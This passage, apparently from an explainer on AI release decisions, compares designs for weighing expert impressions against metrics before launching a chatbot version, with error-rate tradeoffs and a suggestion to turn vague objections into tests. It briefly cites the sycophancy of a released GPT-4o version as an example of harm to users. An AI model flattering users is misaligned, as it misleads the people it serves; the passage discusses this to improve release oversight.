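| Metrics first, experts can veto | 1.2 | 9 |
| Experts record impressions first, any objection holds the release | 0.4 | 13 |

If experts see the metrics first and can only comment, the more likely error is releasing a bad version. In the example, their comments never change the decision, which is the worst case. Users bear most of the harm, as they did with GPT-4o. The company launches on time but may later have to withdraw the version and repair its reputation.

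A veto gives experts real power, but they may hesitate to use it after seeing good results. A company using this design is still likely to release some bad versions, especially those with problems that the metrics don't cover, and these harm users. A mistaken veto hurts the product team and users waiting for an improvement. The expert may also suffer personally for delaying a launch because of a feeling, so a company should protect people who use the veto in good faith.

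When experts record their impressions before anyone opens the metrics, the company is more likely to hold back a good version. The experts may object to a change in style only because it's unfamiliar, and may then defend their first reaction, which is the danger Kahneman saw in early intuition. While the version is held back, the product team loses time and users wait longer. Developers may also waste weeks trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

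In the example, each move down the table prevents 0.8 more bad releases and holds back four more good versions, or five for each bad release prevented. The stricter design is worth it if a bad release does more than five times as much harm as holding back a good one. That seems likely for a chatbot that gives advice about infants, but less likely for one that suggests film titles. If the experts tended to miss the same problems as the metrics, the stricter designs would prevent fewer bad releases for the same number of delays.

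A company can keep delays short by investigating an objection instead of treating it as a final verdict. If a tester says that a new version feels slightly off, the team can ask for the conversations behind that impression, write a test for the behaviour they show and run it on the old and new versions. This might delay a good release by a few days. With GPT-4o, such a test might have turned a vague impression into a measurement of sycophancy before the launch.

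Recording experts' impressions before testing can also help when a badly written test fails a good version. Experts who are sent only the versions that pass will never see the good one that failed. If they try every version first and like one that later fails, the team has a reason to check the test. The experts would need the authority to have a faulty test corrected, because a veto can only stop a release.
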